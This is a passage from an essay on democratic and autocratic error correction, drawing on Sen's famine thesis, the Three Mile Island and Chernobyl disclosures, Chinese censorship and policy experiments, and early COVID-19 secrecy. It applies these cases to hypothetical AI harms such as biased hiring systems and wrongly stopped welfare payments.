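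Bihar had elections and a free press, but its politicians were slow to respond. The national government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was because it considered the state government incompetent, even though the Congress party ran both. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. It lost, and the new government declared one on 20 April 1967. Grain then arrived in large quantities, mostly from the United States. The approaching election had given the old government a reason to hide the problem, but the result brought in a government with less to lose by admitting it. Sen's mechanism eventually worked, but too late for many people.

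Niger's elected president, Mamadou Tandja, also denied that his country had a famine in 2005. He told BBC reporters that "the people of Niger look well-fed" (Rubin 2008, *The Malawi 2002 Famine*). Sudan had competitive elections and a free press during the famine of the late 1980s, but the victims lived in the south. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and that the press largely ignored them. Information was available in both countries, but neither government expected to suffer for doing nothing. De Waal finds more generally that famines in freer countries often strike minorities with little political weight.

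Malawi in 2002 is a different kind of exception, because its government did not hide the crisis. Floods cut the maize harvest by about 30% in early 2001, and in August the agriculture minister warned foreign donors and asked for food. Malawi had held a reasonably fair election in 1999, and its newspapers were fairly free, though the government controlled the main radio stations. People still starved. Estimates of the death toll range from 300–500 to 46,000–85,000, and the highest figures come from scaling up small surveys to the whole country.

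Rubin blames the government's dependence on donors, whom Malawi's voters could not punish as they could their own government. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union had urged Malawi to sell part of its grain reserve. Officials sold all of it, and people with political connections reportedly bought grain cheaply and resold it after prices soared. Donors worried about corruption and overspending then held back aid. Ten years earlier, under the dictator Hastings Banda, the harvest had fallen by about 60% without causing a famine, because donors sent nearly five times as much food aid.

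The Malawian officials did eventually face democratic correction. The president replaced the agriculture minister, and the Anti-Corruption Bureau investigated the grain sales. These steps may deter the next minister from selling the reserve, but they could not relieve the hunger in 2002.

### What counts as a famine, and as a democracy?

How much these cases damage Sen's claim depends on what his terms mean. He sometimes wrote of a "functioning" democracy, and one could say that Malawi's or Niger's was not functioning. But Daniel points out that Sen's 1999 book *Development as Freedom* called Zimbabwe a functioning democracy, at a time when Robert Mugabe dominated its politics and his government harassed journalists. It is hard to include Zimbabwe and exclude Malawi, and excluding both would remove one of Sen's few examples of a very poor democracy that prevented a famine.

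The word "famine" is just as open to interpretation. After 1999, Zimbabwe's food production collapsed and death rates rose sharply, but Daniel argued in 2005 that the country had not had a famine in Sen's sense, because people were dying of the effects of malnutrition and not of outright mass starvation. Bihar seems to fit Sen's descriptions better. He wrote that a famine involves a sudden collapse in food consumption and affects some groups much more than others. In one survey that Myhrvold-Hanssen cites, consumption in parts of Bihar fell from 2,200 calories per person a day to nearly 1,200. In the worst areas, labourers were eating 1,210 calories a day and farmers 1,840.

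Calling a democracy "non-functioning" because it had a famine makes the claim true by definition. A more modest version is consistent with most of the exceptions. It says that very large famines are rare where people can vote and speak freely, and that famines kill fewer people there. This is still an important finding, and it supports the third premise of the error-correction argument.

Sen also accepted that democracies tolerate chronic hunger, which kills more slowly. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that 53% of Indian children under five were malnourished more than half a century after independence, and suggests that newspapers neglect such hunger because it changes too little from day to day to be news. Tudor (2025) reviewed more than fifty statistical analyses and found that democracies are much better than autocracies at preventing early death, including infant deaths, but no better at preventing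 child malnutrition. Parents can see that their child is too thin, but voters elsewhere may not hear about it or blame the government for it.

### Which AI harms resemble famine?

Famine is unusually well suited to democratic correction, for four reasons. People can see it, and they don't need an expert to interpret photographs of starving children. Governments know what to do about it, and the remedy is fairly cheap. Voters can blame the government for failing to act. And a famine usually takes months to develop, so newspapers have time to report it and officials have time to send food. The evidence from famine applies best to AI harms that share these features.

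The table compares famine with four hypothetical AI harms. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and the details could change any of them.

| Harm | Can people see it? | Is there a known remedy? | Would voters blame the government? | How quickly does it develop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Yes | Yes, food or paid work | Usually | Over months |
| A welfare agency's AI system wrongly stops payments | Yes, once victims compare cases | Yes, restore the payments | Yes | Over weeks or months |
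| Many employers use an AI system that rejects good applicants from one group | Rarely | Partly, test the system and replace it | Less than the developer or employers | Over years |
| Doctors who rely on AI diagnosis lose the skill to catch its errors | Not until the AI fails | Doctors disagree | Unlikely | Over years |
| Criminals use AI to shut down a power grid | Yes | Partly, restore power and improve defences | Perhaps, for weak defences | Within hours |

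The welfare system is the case most like a famine. Its victims know that their money has stopped, reporters can interview them, and a minister can order the agency to pay. Even so, Bihar and Sudan suggest that elections and a free press may not be enough. If the people who lose their payments are few, poor and unpopular, most voters may not care, or may believe the agency when it calls them cheats.

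Harm from the hiring system is much harder to notice. An applicant who is rejected cannot tell whether the system treated her unfairly or another candidate was better. Only someone who could compare thousands of decisions would be able to tell, and the developer and the employers hold those records. A free press can do little about a harm its reporters cannot see. If the developer is in another country, the government may also be in Malawi's position, where it answers to the victims but depends on an organisation that does not.

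The doctors' loss of skill is more like chronic hunger. It grows slightly each year, without any single newsworthy event or anyone in particular to blame. It may also be unclear whether the loss is a problem, since patients could still be better off if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the doctors used to. Critics can raise false alarms even about famine. According to Daniel, Senegal once had to return aid and apologise after exaggerated local reports convinced its government that a famine was coming. But officials can check a report of famine by visiting the villages and looking at the grain stores, whereas they would need a carefully designed trial to find out whether doctors have lost a skill they seldom use.

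The attack on the power grid easily meets the first condition, but it would be over before a newspaper could influence anyone's response. Sen's argument is still relevant, because incentives can work in advance. Indian governments have often sent food before large numbers of people died, because they knew voters would punish them otherwise. Similarly, ministers who expect to be blamed for a blackout have a reason to strengthen the grid beforehand.

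They would have less to show voters, though. In a drought, voters can see the dry fields and the relief works and give the government credit. In Besley and Burgess's model, a self-interested politician acts to earn that credit. Voters who have never lived through an AI attack on the grid would notice the cost of the new defences on their electricity bills, but might never learn whether the defences had stopped anything.

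## What do Chernobyl and Three Mile Island show about disclosure?

Anyone can recognise a famine, but usually only specialists can recognise a fault in a nuclear reactor, and most of them work for the organisations that build or run it. Reactors are therefore a better guide than famine to hidden faults in machines. Of the two best-known reactor accidents of the Cold War, one happened in a democracy and the other in an autocracy. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted, although very little radioactivity escaped. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive dust across Europe.

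Smaller failures had revealed the fault behind each accident before it happened. Engineers in both countries reported the danger, but no one removed it in time. The two governments differed much more in what they told the public and how candidly they explained the accidents afterwards.

### A stuck valve and a faulty emergency stop

The trouble at Three Mile Island began when a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping. The operators believed the valve was shut because they relied on a control-room light that showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another gauge suggested that the system was too full of water, so they cut the flow from the emergency cooling pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor's core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired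 by John Kemeny, concluded that this would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. Its cooling water also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going. When more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil still more water.

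The other danger came from the control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction because they absorb neutrons strongly. A length of graphite hung below each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. The emergency stop could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds.

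On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps, and they had raised nearly all the rods. They pressed the emergency stop, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, that the descending rods were probably a decisive factor.

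### Warnings before the accidents

In September 1977, 18 months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, warned that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel and urged the company to send operators clear instructions.

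He wrote his memo 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the company sent no instructions. The President's Commission found that the company had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors. A valve had stuck at Three Mile Island itself a year before the accident, and the utility had responded by installing the light that later confused the operators.

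Warnings also reached the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of its officials pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent his analysis of the problem to both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to look at what the operators had done at Davis-Besse. One week before the accident, according to the President's Commission, he used the agency's open-door policy to meet directly with two commissioners, who thought the matter deserved more study.

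The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse incident, but listed it as a valve malfunction and left out the operators' mistake. A reporter who read it would have had little reason to think that operators elsewhere needed new instructions. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the NRC for having no systematic way to look for danger signs in reports from plants. Democratic oversight had identified the problem, as its defenders hope it will, but the NRC had still not corrected it by March 1979.

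Soviet engineers had more time. In November 1975 an accident at the first full-size RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a ministry commission recognised in 1976 that the reactor needed a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one until after the Chernobyl disaster. In September 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's Unit 1. In late 1983, tests on two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, showed that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. Unit 4 exploded less than two and a half years later.

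The reactor's chief designer told other plants about the finding and proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but nobody imposed the limits. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the matter was apparently forgotten, and that many people seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

Soviet leaders heard about some of this neglect on 3 July 1986, at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Viktor Bryukhanov, who had run the Chernobyl plant since 1970, said he had not known about the Leningrad accident, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), by an aide to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, records the energy minister admitting that they had studied neither that accident nor the one in 1982.

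The two industries had similar reasons to ignore bad news. American manufacturers and utilities knew that reporting a problem might bring costly new rules. At Chernobyl, pay depended on how much electricity the plant produced. Neither regulator was fully independent. Congress had created the NRC to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but one of its commissioners thought it was still geared to nurturing the industry. Until 1984, the Soviet nuclear safety committee belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. *Nuclear power after Chernobyl*, an article in *Science*, lists complacency and operators' poor understanding of their plants as further similarities.

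Critics did run different risks in the two countries. Nikolai Dollezhal, whose institute had designed the RBMK, warned in a party journal in 1979 against building nuclear plants in densely populated areas. Gorbachev told the Politburo that officials had dismissed Dollezhal as incompetent and humiliated him at a press conference. The American inspector could keep pressing his case and eventually got a hearing. That is a real advantage, but the hearing came too late to make any difference. The most important American warning never left a private company, so voters and reporters could not see it, and private AI companies may hold similar warnings.

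### What the public heard

Americans learned of the accident at Three Mile Island the morning it happened, but much of what they heard over the following days was wrong. The President's Commission found that the utility played down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Later that week, the NRC was the source of exaggerated stories. Its experts made scientific errors about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor, and the agency was slow to confirm that the bubble was less dangerous than people feared. Many reporters knew too little science to explain radiation releases, and some of their stories were too garbled to be useful.

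The Three Mile Island inquiry found no systematic attempt at a cover-up, partly because the officials were confused themselves, but it concluded that they and the press had served the public poorly. More than two days after the accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave.

The Soviet government evacuated people sooner than that, but it told them far less. The explosion happened early on a Saturday, and people in Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers, spent the day much as usual. Gorbachev later complained that children had been playing outdoors and couples celebrating weddings nearby. On Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, buses evacuated nearly 50,000 people. The government made no public announcement until Monday evening, after Swedish scientists had detected the radioactivity. Savranskaya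 (2020) reports in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that even the CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden.

The people of Kiev, about 100 kilometres from the plant, heard nothing about the accident for several days. In *Chernobyl*, a 1992 article on the effects of secrecy, the physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson report that Wilson asked Valerii Legasov why. Legasov, who had led the Soviet delegation that explained the accident to foreign experts, replied that officials should not confuse the public with something they did not yet understand themselves. Shlyakhter and Wilson write that this view was common among honourable people in the Soviet Union because they feared panic above all.

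Three Mile Island partly supports Legasov's reply, since American officials spoke before they understood the accident and alarmed people unnecessarily. Openness did not fully satisfy the public in Sweden either, where the authorities' assessments changed as new data came in. But nobody in Kiev could openly challenge the official silence, while Americans who heard a false statement from the utility could hear a different one from the NRC or the governor, and reporters could ask why they disagreed.

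That silence could harm people's health. Radioactive iodine falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a warning about milk has to come early. In early May 1986, private citizens in south-eastern Belorussia (now Belarus) rightly urged children not to drink milk, but Shlyakhter and Wilson report that the authorities stopped them for fear of panic. By the time Gorbachev first spoke about the accident on television, 18 days after the explosion, nearly four-fifths of the iodine had decayed. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people from the affected areas who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Contaminated milk probably caused many of them.

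### Two official explanations

President Jimmy Carter set up the Kemeny inquiry two weeks after Three Mile Island. Its 12 members included a trade union president, the head of a conservation society and a woman who lived near the plant. They heard witnesses under oath in public, and their staff took more than 150 formal depositions. They gave Carter their report on 30 October 1979, seven months after the accident.

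Other investigators had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission agreed that the operators had made the accident much worse, but blamed their mistakes on poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier accidents. It also concluded that the NRC, as it then existed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

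Before the end of 1979, the year of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share reports of failures. The NRC required better training, better emergency plans, and control room indicators that show whether a relief valve is actually open. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since, but meltdowns were already rare, so this is only weak evidence that the reforms worked.

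The Soviet government explained Chernobyl to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986. Its report was unusually detailed, and experts who had read it told the Los Angeles Times that it acknowledged flaws in the reactor's design (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*). But the report put most of the blame on the operators and did not mention that the control rods could speed up the reaction.

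Soviet leaders knew about this defect. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, had described it to the Politburo on 3 July. At the same meeting, the energy minister said that foreign experts had already modelled the accident and asked whether the government should now lie to the IAEA. According to Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev responded to his colleagues' evasions by saying that "there are no interests that should force us to hide the truth". The delegation still took an incomplete account to Vienna. Shortly before the trip, Legasov had one of its members remove about six pages on heavy contamination in Belorussia and Russia. Legasov said he had orders from higher up. The government then declared the Vienna report secret at home, so foreigners could read more about the accident than Soviet citizens could.

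The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and based their first report, INSAG-1, on it in September 1986. Some analysts abroad then found that the steam effect alone could not easily reproduce the power surge that Soviet scientists had described, and suggested the rods as the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the defect at a conference in 1987, but their government's official account still blamed the staff. That year a Soviet court imprisoned Bryukhanov and five colleagues. A new Soviet commission under the nuclear engineer Nikolai Shteynberg published a much fuller account in 1991, and the IAEA's advisers revised their conclusions in INSAG-7 the following year.

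In INSAG-7, the IAEA's advisers withdrew several accusations against the operators. For example, Soviet experts had said in 1986 that safety procedures forbade running the reactor for long at such low power, but no such rule existed. The advisers still thought the operators had been wrong to change the test on the spot.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the clearest warning to the accident | 18 months | About 28 months |
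| Time from the accident to the first public announcement | A few hours | Nearly three days |
| Time to the first detailed official account | Seven months | Four months |
| Time to a full official account of the main known faults | Seven months | Five years in the Soviet Union, six and a half at the IAEA |

The Soviet government published a detailed explanation sooner than the American inquiry did, but a full one took years longer. Foreign scientists did not have to trust the Soviet delegation, because they could run the figures themselves and see that something was missing. Popper argued that a Robinson Crusoe doing science alone would lack this kind of outside check.

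Secrecy did not prevent quick repairs, however. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, Soviet engineers announced changes to the remaining RBMK reactors. They raised the minimum number of rods that operators had to keep in the core from 15 to 30 and altered the equipment so that operators could no longer fully withdraw most rods. Later they added a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the old rods. In terms of the five steps of correction, people with authority acted before the government had disclosed the fault to the public. A frightened government can evidently fix a machine while misleading people about it, which counts against any simple claim that correction requires openness. But the repairs did not help families who did not know whether their milk was safe.

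### Secrecy or failure to act?

Shlyakhter and Wilson call Chernobyl the inevitable result of secrecy. They argue that people who hide accidents can learn only from their own mistakes. The Leningrad accident fits this argument well. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, said he had known nothing about earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

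It fits the rod defect less well, because the designers did tell other organisations about it. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the plant's own history, says that the managers of every RBMK plant also knew. The operators did not know about it, and their instructions told them to shut the reactor down with the button that could make it explode. The information reached people who did nothing about it and went no further, much as had happened at Babcock & Wilcox.

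Secrecy may still explain why the designers got away with not delivering the limits they had promised. The IAEA's advisers thought that independent reviewers would surely have found the defects. The designers already knew about this defect, so outside reviewers would have helped more by asking, month after month, why the limits had not arrived. American reviewers asked similar questions before Three Mile Island, and the NRC neglected them. Independent critics make action more likely, but they can't guarantee it.

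Gorbachev told the Politburo that the party's Central Committee could have prevented the accident if it had received correct information in time. That would excuse the party's leaders, but the KGB had reported numerous flaws in the plant's construction to the party's governing bodies, bypassing the ministry and the specialists, according to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026). A list of reports to and from the Central Committee in the Wilson Center Digital Archive includes one from the KGB in February 1979. These reports concerned poor construction rather than the badly designed rods, so they may not have revealed the most important fault. But they do show that the leadership received warnings about the plant, and that the people best able to judge those warnings may never have seen them.

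### What two accidents can prove

Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island for physical reasons that have little to do with disclosure, so it is a mistake to credit a free press with the difference in death tolls. The President's Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine escaped at Three Mile Island, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system and another 10.6 million in water inside the containment building. A sealed building and a different kind of reactor protected Pennsylvania from the plant operators' mistakes. Chernobyl had only partial containment, and the Shteynberg commission did not think there was enough research to say how much full containment would have helped.

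Secrecy and weak regulation probably helped Chernobyl's dangerous reactor design, the RBMK, get built. The design broke the Soviet Union's own safety rules in several ways, and its designers never listed the violations for the regulator as those rules required. According to Chornobyl NPP, the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on demonstrating that nuclear plants were safe. If secrecy and weak regulation did contribute, subtracting the effect of the design from the comparison would also remove part of the effect of the political system. Two cases are too few to show how large that part is, and the lack of money may have mattered as well.

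Severity also affected what each government disclosed. A catastrophe gives a government more to hide, but it may also be harder to conceal. The Soviet Union had kept quiet for decades about a large radiation accident at Kyshtym in 1957, and it might have kept quiet about Chernobyl for longer if the wind had not carried radioactive dust to Sweden. So Chernobyl may make the Soviet system look more open than it usually was.

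Even without these complications, one accident from each system is very little evidence. If democracies and autocracies were equally likely to investigate an accident candidly, and each did so half the time, we would still find a candid democracy and an evasive autocracy a quarter of the time by chance (0.5 × 0.5). Other cases don't all favor democracies either. Britain withheld the full inquiry report on its 1957 Windscale reactor fire, and Japan failed to act on tsunami warnings before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

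The evidence for a democratic advantage is therefore much stronger in what happened after the accidents than in what happened before them. Beforehand, people in both countries who knew about the danger failed to pass on the warning or act on it. Afterwards, the American inquiry publicly criticised its own government's regulator within seven months, while Soviet leaders approved an explanation that left out a defect they knew about. This contrast does not depend on how much radioactivity escaped, although the larger disaster gave the Soviet government more reason to be evasive.

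The timing of the Soviet correction also supports the case for openness. Gorbachev was already loosening censorship when his experts went to Vienna, but Soviet citizens could criticise their government far more freely by the time the Shteynberg commission began work in 1990, and the commission's account was much more honest than the one given in Vienna. Greater freedom cannot explain all of the improvement, because scientists had also had four more years to study the accident, but much of what they now published about the rods was already known in 1986.

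Because the Kemeny report was public, Soviet engineers could have learned from the American accident without having one of their own. Its findings about training, control rooms and the sharing of experience applied to their plants too. But after Three Mile Island, the leaders of the Soviet nuclear industry announced that such an accident was impossible under socialism. When Gorbachev asked Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, whether he had followed foreign experience, Bryukhanov said he knew of it only from Soviet journals. The IAEA's director general later wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

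## How do autocracies find and correct their own mistakes?

An autocracy can correct a mistake when its rulers know about it and want to fix it. The Soviet Union, for example, repaired its reactors after Chernobyl without an opposition or a free press. But rulers often don't know about a mistake, because the people who could tell them are afraid to. Some autocrats have therefore set up substitutes for open criticism, the most extensive of which are in China, and these work fairly well on certain kinds of mistake.

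### Why rulers hear good news

Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that a ruler with great power over people cannot tell whether they admire him or only pretend to. The dilemma is that the more they fear him, the less he learns about what they think, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

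Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put this into a mathematical model. Suppose a ruler is popular with probability p. If he is popular, people cheer him. If he is unpopular, they still cheer with probability q, which rises with repression. When he hears cheering, the chance that he is really popular is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, cheering raises that chance to 87% when repression is mild and q is 0.1, but only to 43% when repression is severe and q is 0.9. In the second case he learns almost nothing from the cheering, and must either order a crackdown he may not need or risk an uprising he did not expect. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and he was dead within four days.

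Repression also makes crackdowns easier, however, so a very harsh ruler may be badly informed and still secure in power. This is bad for error correction, because a ruler who can stay in power without knowing the truth has less reason to look for it.

The model is about popularity, but reports from officials have the same weakness. A report that a vaccination campaign is going well tells the government little if officials would have sent the same report about a failing campaign. After the 1937 Soviet census produced unwelcome results, the government executed the civil servants in charge, which showed their successors the danger of reporting unwelcome figures.

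### Inflated growth and missing complaints

Towns usually become brighter at night as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake satellite records of that light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared night-time light with officially reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The same increase in light corresponded to higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. His data cover 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

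Two patterns suggest that autocracies manipulate their growth figures, rather than having different kinds of economy that produce less light for the same growth. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy, in *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot check. He did not find it in trade, which other countries also record. In an earlier draft, Martinez also looked at poor countries that qualified for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank. The exaggeration appeared only after they became too rich to qualify, when they no longer gained anything by looking poor. The evidence on China is more disputed, and some of the studies he cites find that its official figures may understate growth.

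A government can publish inflated statistics and keep accurate ones for itself, so inflated figures don't prove that its rulers are misinformed. In China, though, provincial officials overstate growth in their reports to the national government, according to research by the political scientist Jeremy Wallace that Martinez cites. From 2000 to 2009, the gap between a province's reported growth and the growth in its electricity use was about one percentage point wider in years when its governor or party secretary changed. Officials have the most to gain from a good figure when their superiors are deciding on promotions.

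China's national leaders noticed that rewarding officials for growth figures caused trouble. *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, Thornton's review of Wallace's book, recounts how Xi Jinping warned officials in 2013 against treating colleagues as heroes on the basis of GDP growth alone. But leaders can know that a figure is unreliable without knowing the true figure.

Leaked emails from one Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province, show more directly what superiors do not hear. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) analyses these emails, which came from the prefecture's propaganda department. The department monitored citizens' online complaints, and the emails contained 643 monitoring reports covering 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014. The department sent some reports to the provincial government and kept others within the prefecture.

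Complaints about matters such as schools and pollution were more likely to reach the province than accusations of embezzlement or violence by the prefecture's own government. The department also tended to withhold accusations against county officials who had workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders. It mostly omitted information instead of inventing good news, which may make the deception harder to punish.

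Citizens had noticed the wrongdoing and disclosed it, and most of their complaints stayed on public websites. The wrongdoing went uncorrected because only superiors could punish the officials, and the officials controlled what those superiors read. By December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had implicated none of the prefecture's leaders, even those citizens had accused. We can't tell from one prefecture how common this is, but its officials had ordinary motives.

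### Criticism within limits

A ruler who suspects his officials are lying can let outsiders report on them. The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that dictators face a trade-off, because freer media expose incompetent officials but also help citizens judge the dictator. They predicted that oil-rich dictators, who depend less on competent officials, would allow less press freedom, and data from many countries supported the prediction.

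*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) describes a related model in which a regime permits investigative reporting on junior officials but allows less of it when discontent is high. The regime gets many of the benefits of free media while avoiding the risk that people discover how widespread discontent is. But it may have the most to learn at the times when it restricts reporting.

Chinese practice resembled this model in the early 2000s, when newspapers such as Southern Weekly often exposed abuses by lower officials. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, says that such reporting has become much rarer under Xi. One exception, it says, was a June 2026 investigation into the death of a township civil servant who drowned while fishing with a senior local official.

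Ordinary people could also criticise the government online. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% overall, but they were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the state or its leaders than other posts. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together. When discussion of such an event surged, the share of posts they removed rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell slightly when discussion of government policy or other news surged.

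In one case, censors removed posts about a false rumour that salt protected people from radiation, apparently because it had set off a rush to buy salt. They also removed many angry posts about battery factories that had given children lead poisoning, including posts that said hospitals were withholding test results. Villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers. A government needs to hear that children are being poisoned, but the same news is likely to bring parents onto the streets, so the most serious mistakes can attract the most censorship.

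The study is limited because its data predate Xi's leadership and exclude what people were too frightened to write. It also found that censors removed criticism of censorship itself, even though they allowed complaints about many policies.

The government also invites complaints directly. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, ran an online experiment with 2,103 county governments, about a third of which responded to citizens' demands. Officials responded more often when the writer threatened to take collective action or tell the officials' superiors. An older system lets citizens petition higher offices in writing or in person. But for years the central government judged local officials partly by how many petitioners reached Beijing, so some officials intercepted and detained petitioners.

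Autocracies can look for mistakes by sending inspectors who do not work for the people they inspect. The Chinese Communist Party's discipline commission sends teams into provinces, ministries and state companies, and the party has punished more than a million officials since 2012. But the inspectors answer to the top leaders and cannot investigate those leaders on their own initiative. The leaders can also use the commission against rivals, which gives officials another reason to hide problems.

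### Local trials

China has also used something close to Popper's piecemeal method. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann showed how its central government let local officials try policies and then spread the ones it liked. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents and reports. Of the policies that prefectures carried out between 2004 and 2020, 82% had begun as local initiatives. Most of these spread from one local government to another without any explicit action by the centre. Even when local governments carried out central orders, they often rewrote them to suit local needs, according to VoxChina's summary of the research.

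Local trials keep failures small, but their results are only useful if the trials are fair tests of the policy. Wang and Yang (2025) found in *Policy Experimentation in China* that most of China's policy experiments since 1980 took place in unusually favourable places. Local politicians also put in extra effort and resources that the rest of the country could not match.

Suppose ten prosperous counties test a new rural clinic, and their leaders, hoping for promotion, staff it with the best doctors they can find. The clinic will look better there than it would in a poor county with ordinary staff. Wang and Yang found that China's central government did not fully allow for such advantages when it judged trial results. A democracy can make the same mistake, though its opposition and press are freer to point out how the government chose the counties.

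This system has also become less experimental. Luo and colleagues show that the share of top-down policies in local portfolios has risen by 40% since 2013. Officials used to be promoted for pioneering policies and are now promoted for carrying out central ones. Top-down industrial policies suit local conditions less well and do less to increase output, patents and exports. Centralisation does help good ideas spread, because officials competing for the same promotions had been reluctant to copy each other. But Luo and colleagues estimate that the losses outweigh this gain.

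An autocracy can learn from local experiments, which counts against any claim that only democracies do. But Chinese officials experimented because their superiors rewarded it, and when the rewards changed, local governments had no independent power to preserve the old system.

### Changing course after Mao

One of China's largest policy corrections was its return from collective to household farming. In 1961, after the Great Leap Forward, officials in Anhui province let households farm their own plots, but Mao Zedong's government stopped the practice the following year. In late 1978, two years after Mao's death, 18 farmers in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide their collective's land among their families. National policy still forbade this, but the provincial party secretary tolerated such arrangements, and harvests improved. By the end of 1983, nearly all of China's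 rural households were farming under similar contracts.

All five steps had finally succeeded without a vote, on a scale few democracies have matched. But officials had known of a workable remedy in 1961, and the country took about 20 years to adopt it. The obstacle was Mao, whom nobody could remove and few dared to contradict. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister Mao had dismissed for criticising the Great Leap Forward, died four years before the party cleared his name in December 1978.

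The new leaders also limited how far the criticism could go. In 1981 the party formally condemned the Cultural Revolution, the decade of upheaval Mao began in 1966, but held that his achievements outweighed his errors. By then a court had sentenced Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had called for democracy on a public wall in Beijing, to 15 years in prison. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful of the new leaders, could reverse Mao's policies without giving anyone a safe way to challenge his own.

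### COVID-19

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with a pneumonia resembling SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people worldwide in 2002–03. On 30 December the eye doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private online chat. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. The city announced 27 pneumonia cases on 31 December, but then reported no new cases during much of the annual political meetings of Wuhan and its province, Hubei.

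The central government, and not only local officials, failed to disclose what it knew about the outbreak for at least the six days from 14 to 20 January. Xi later said that he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. According to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained, the head of the National Health Commission privately warned provincial officials on 14 January that the situation was severe. The government did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

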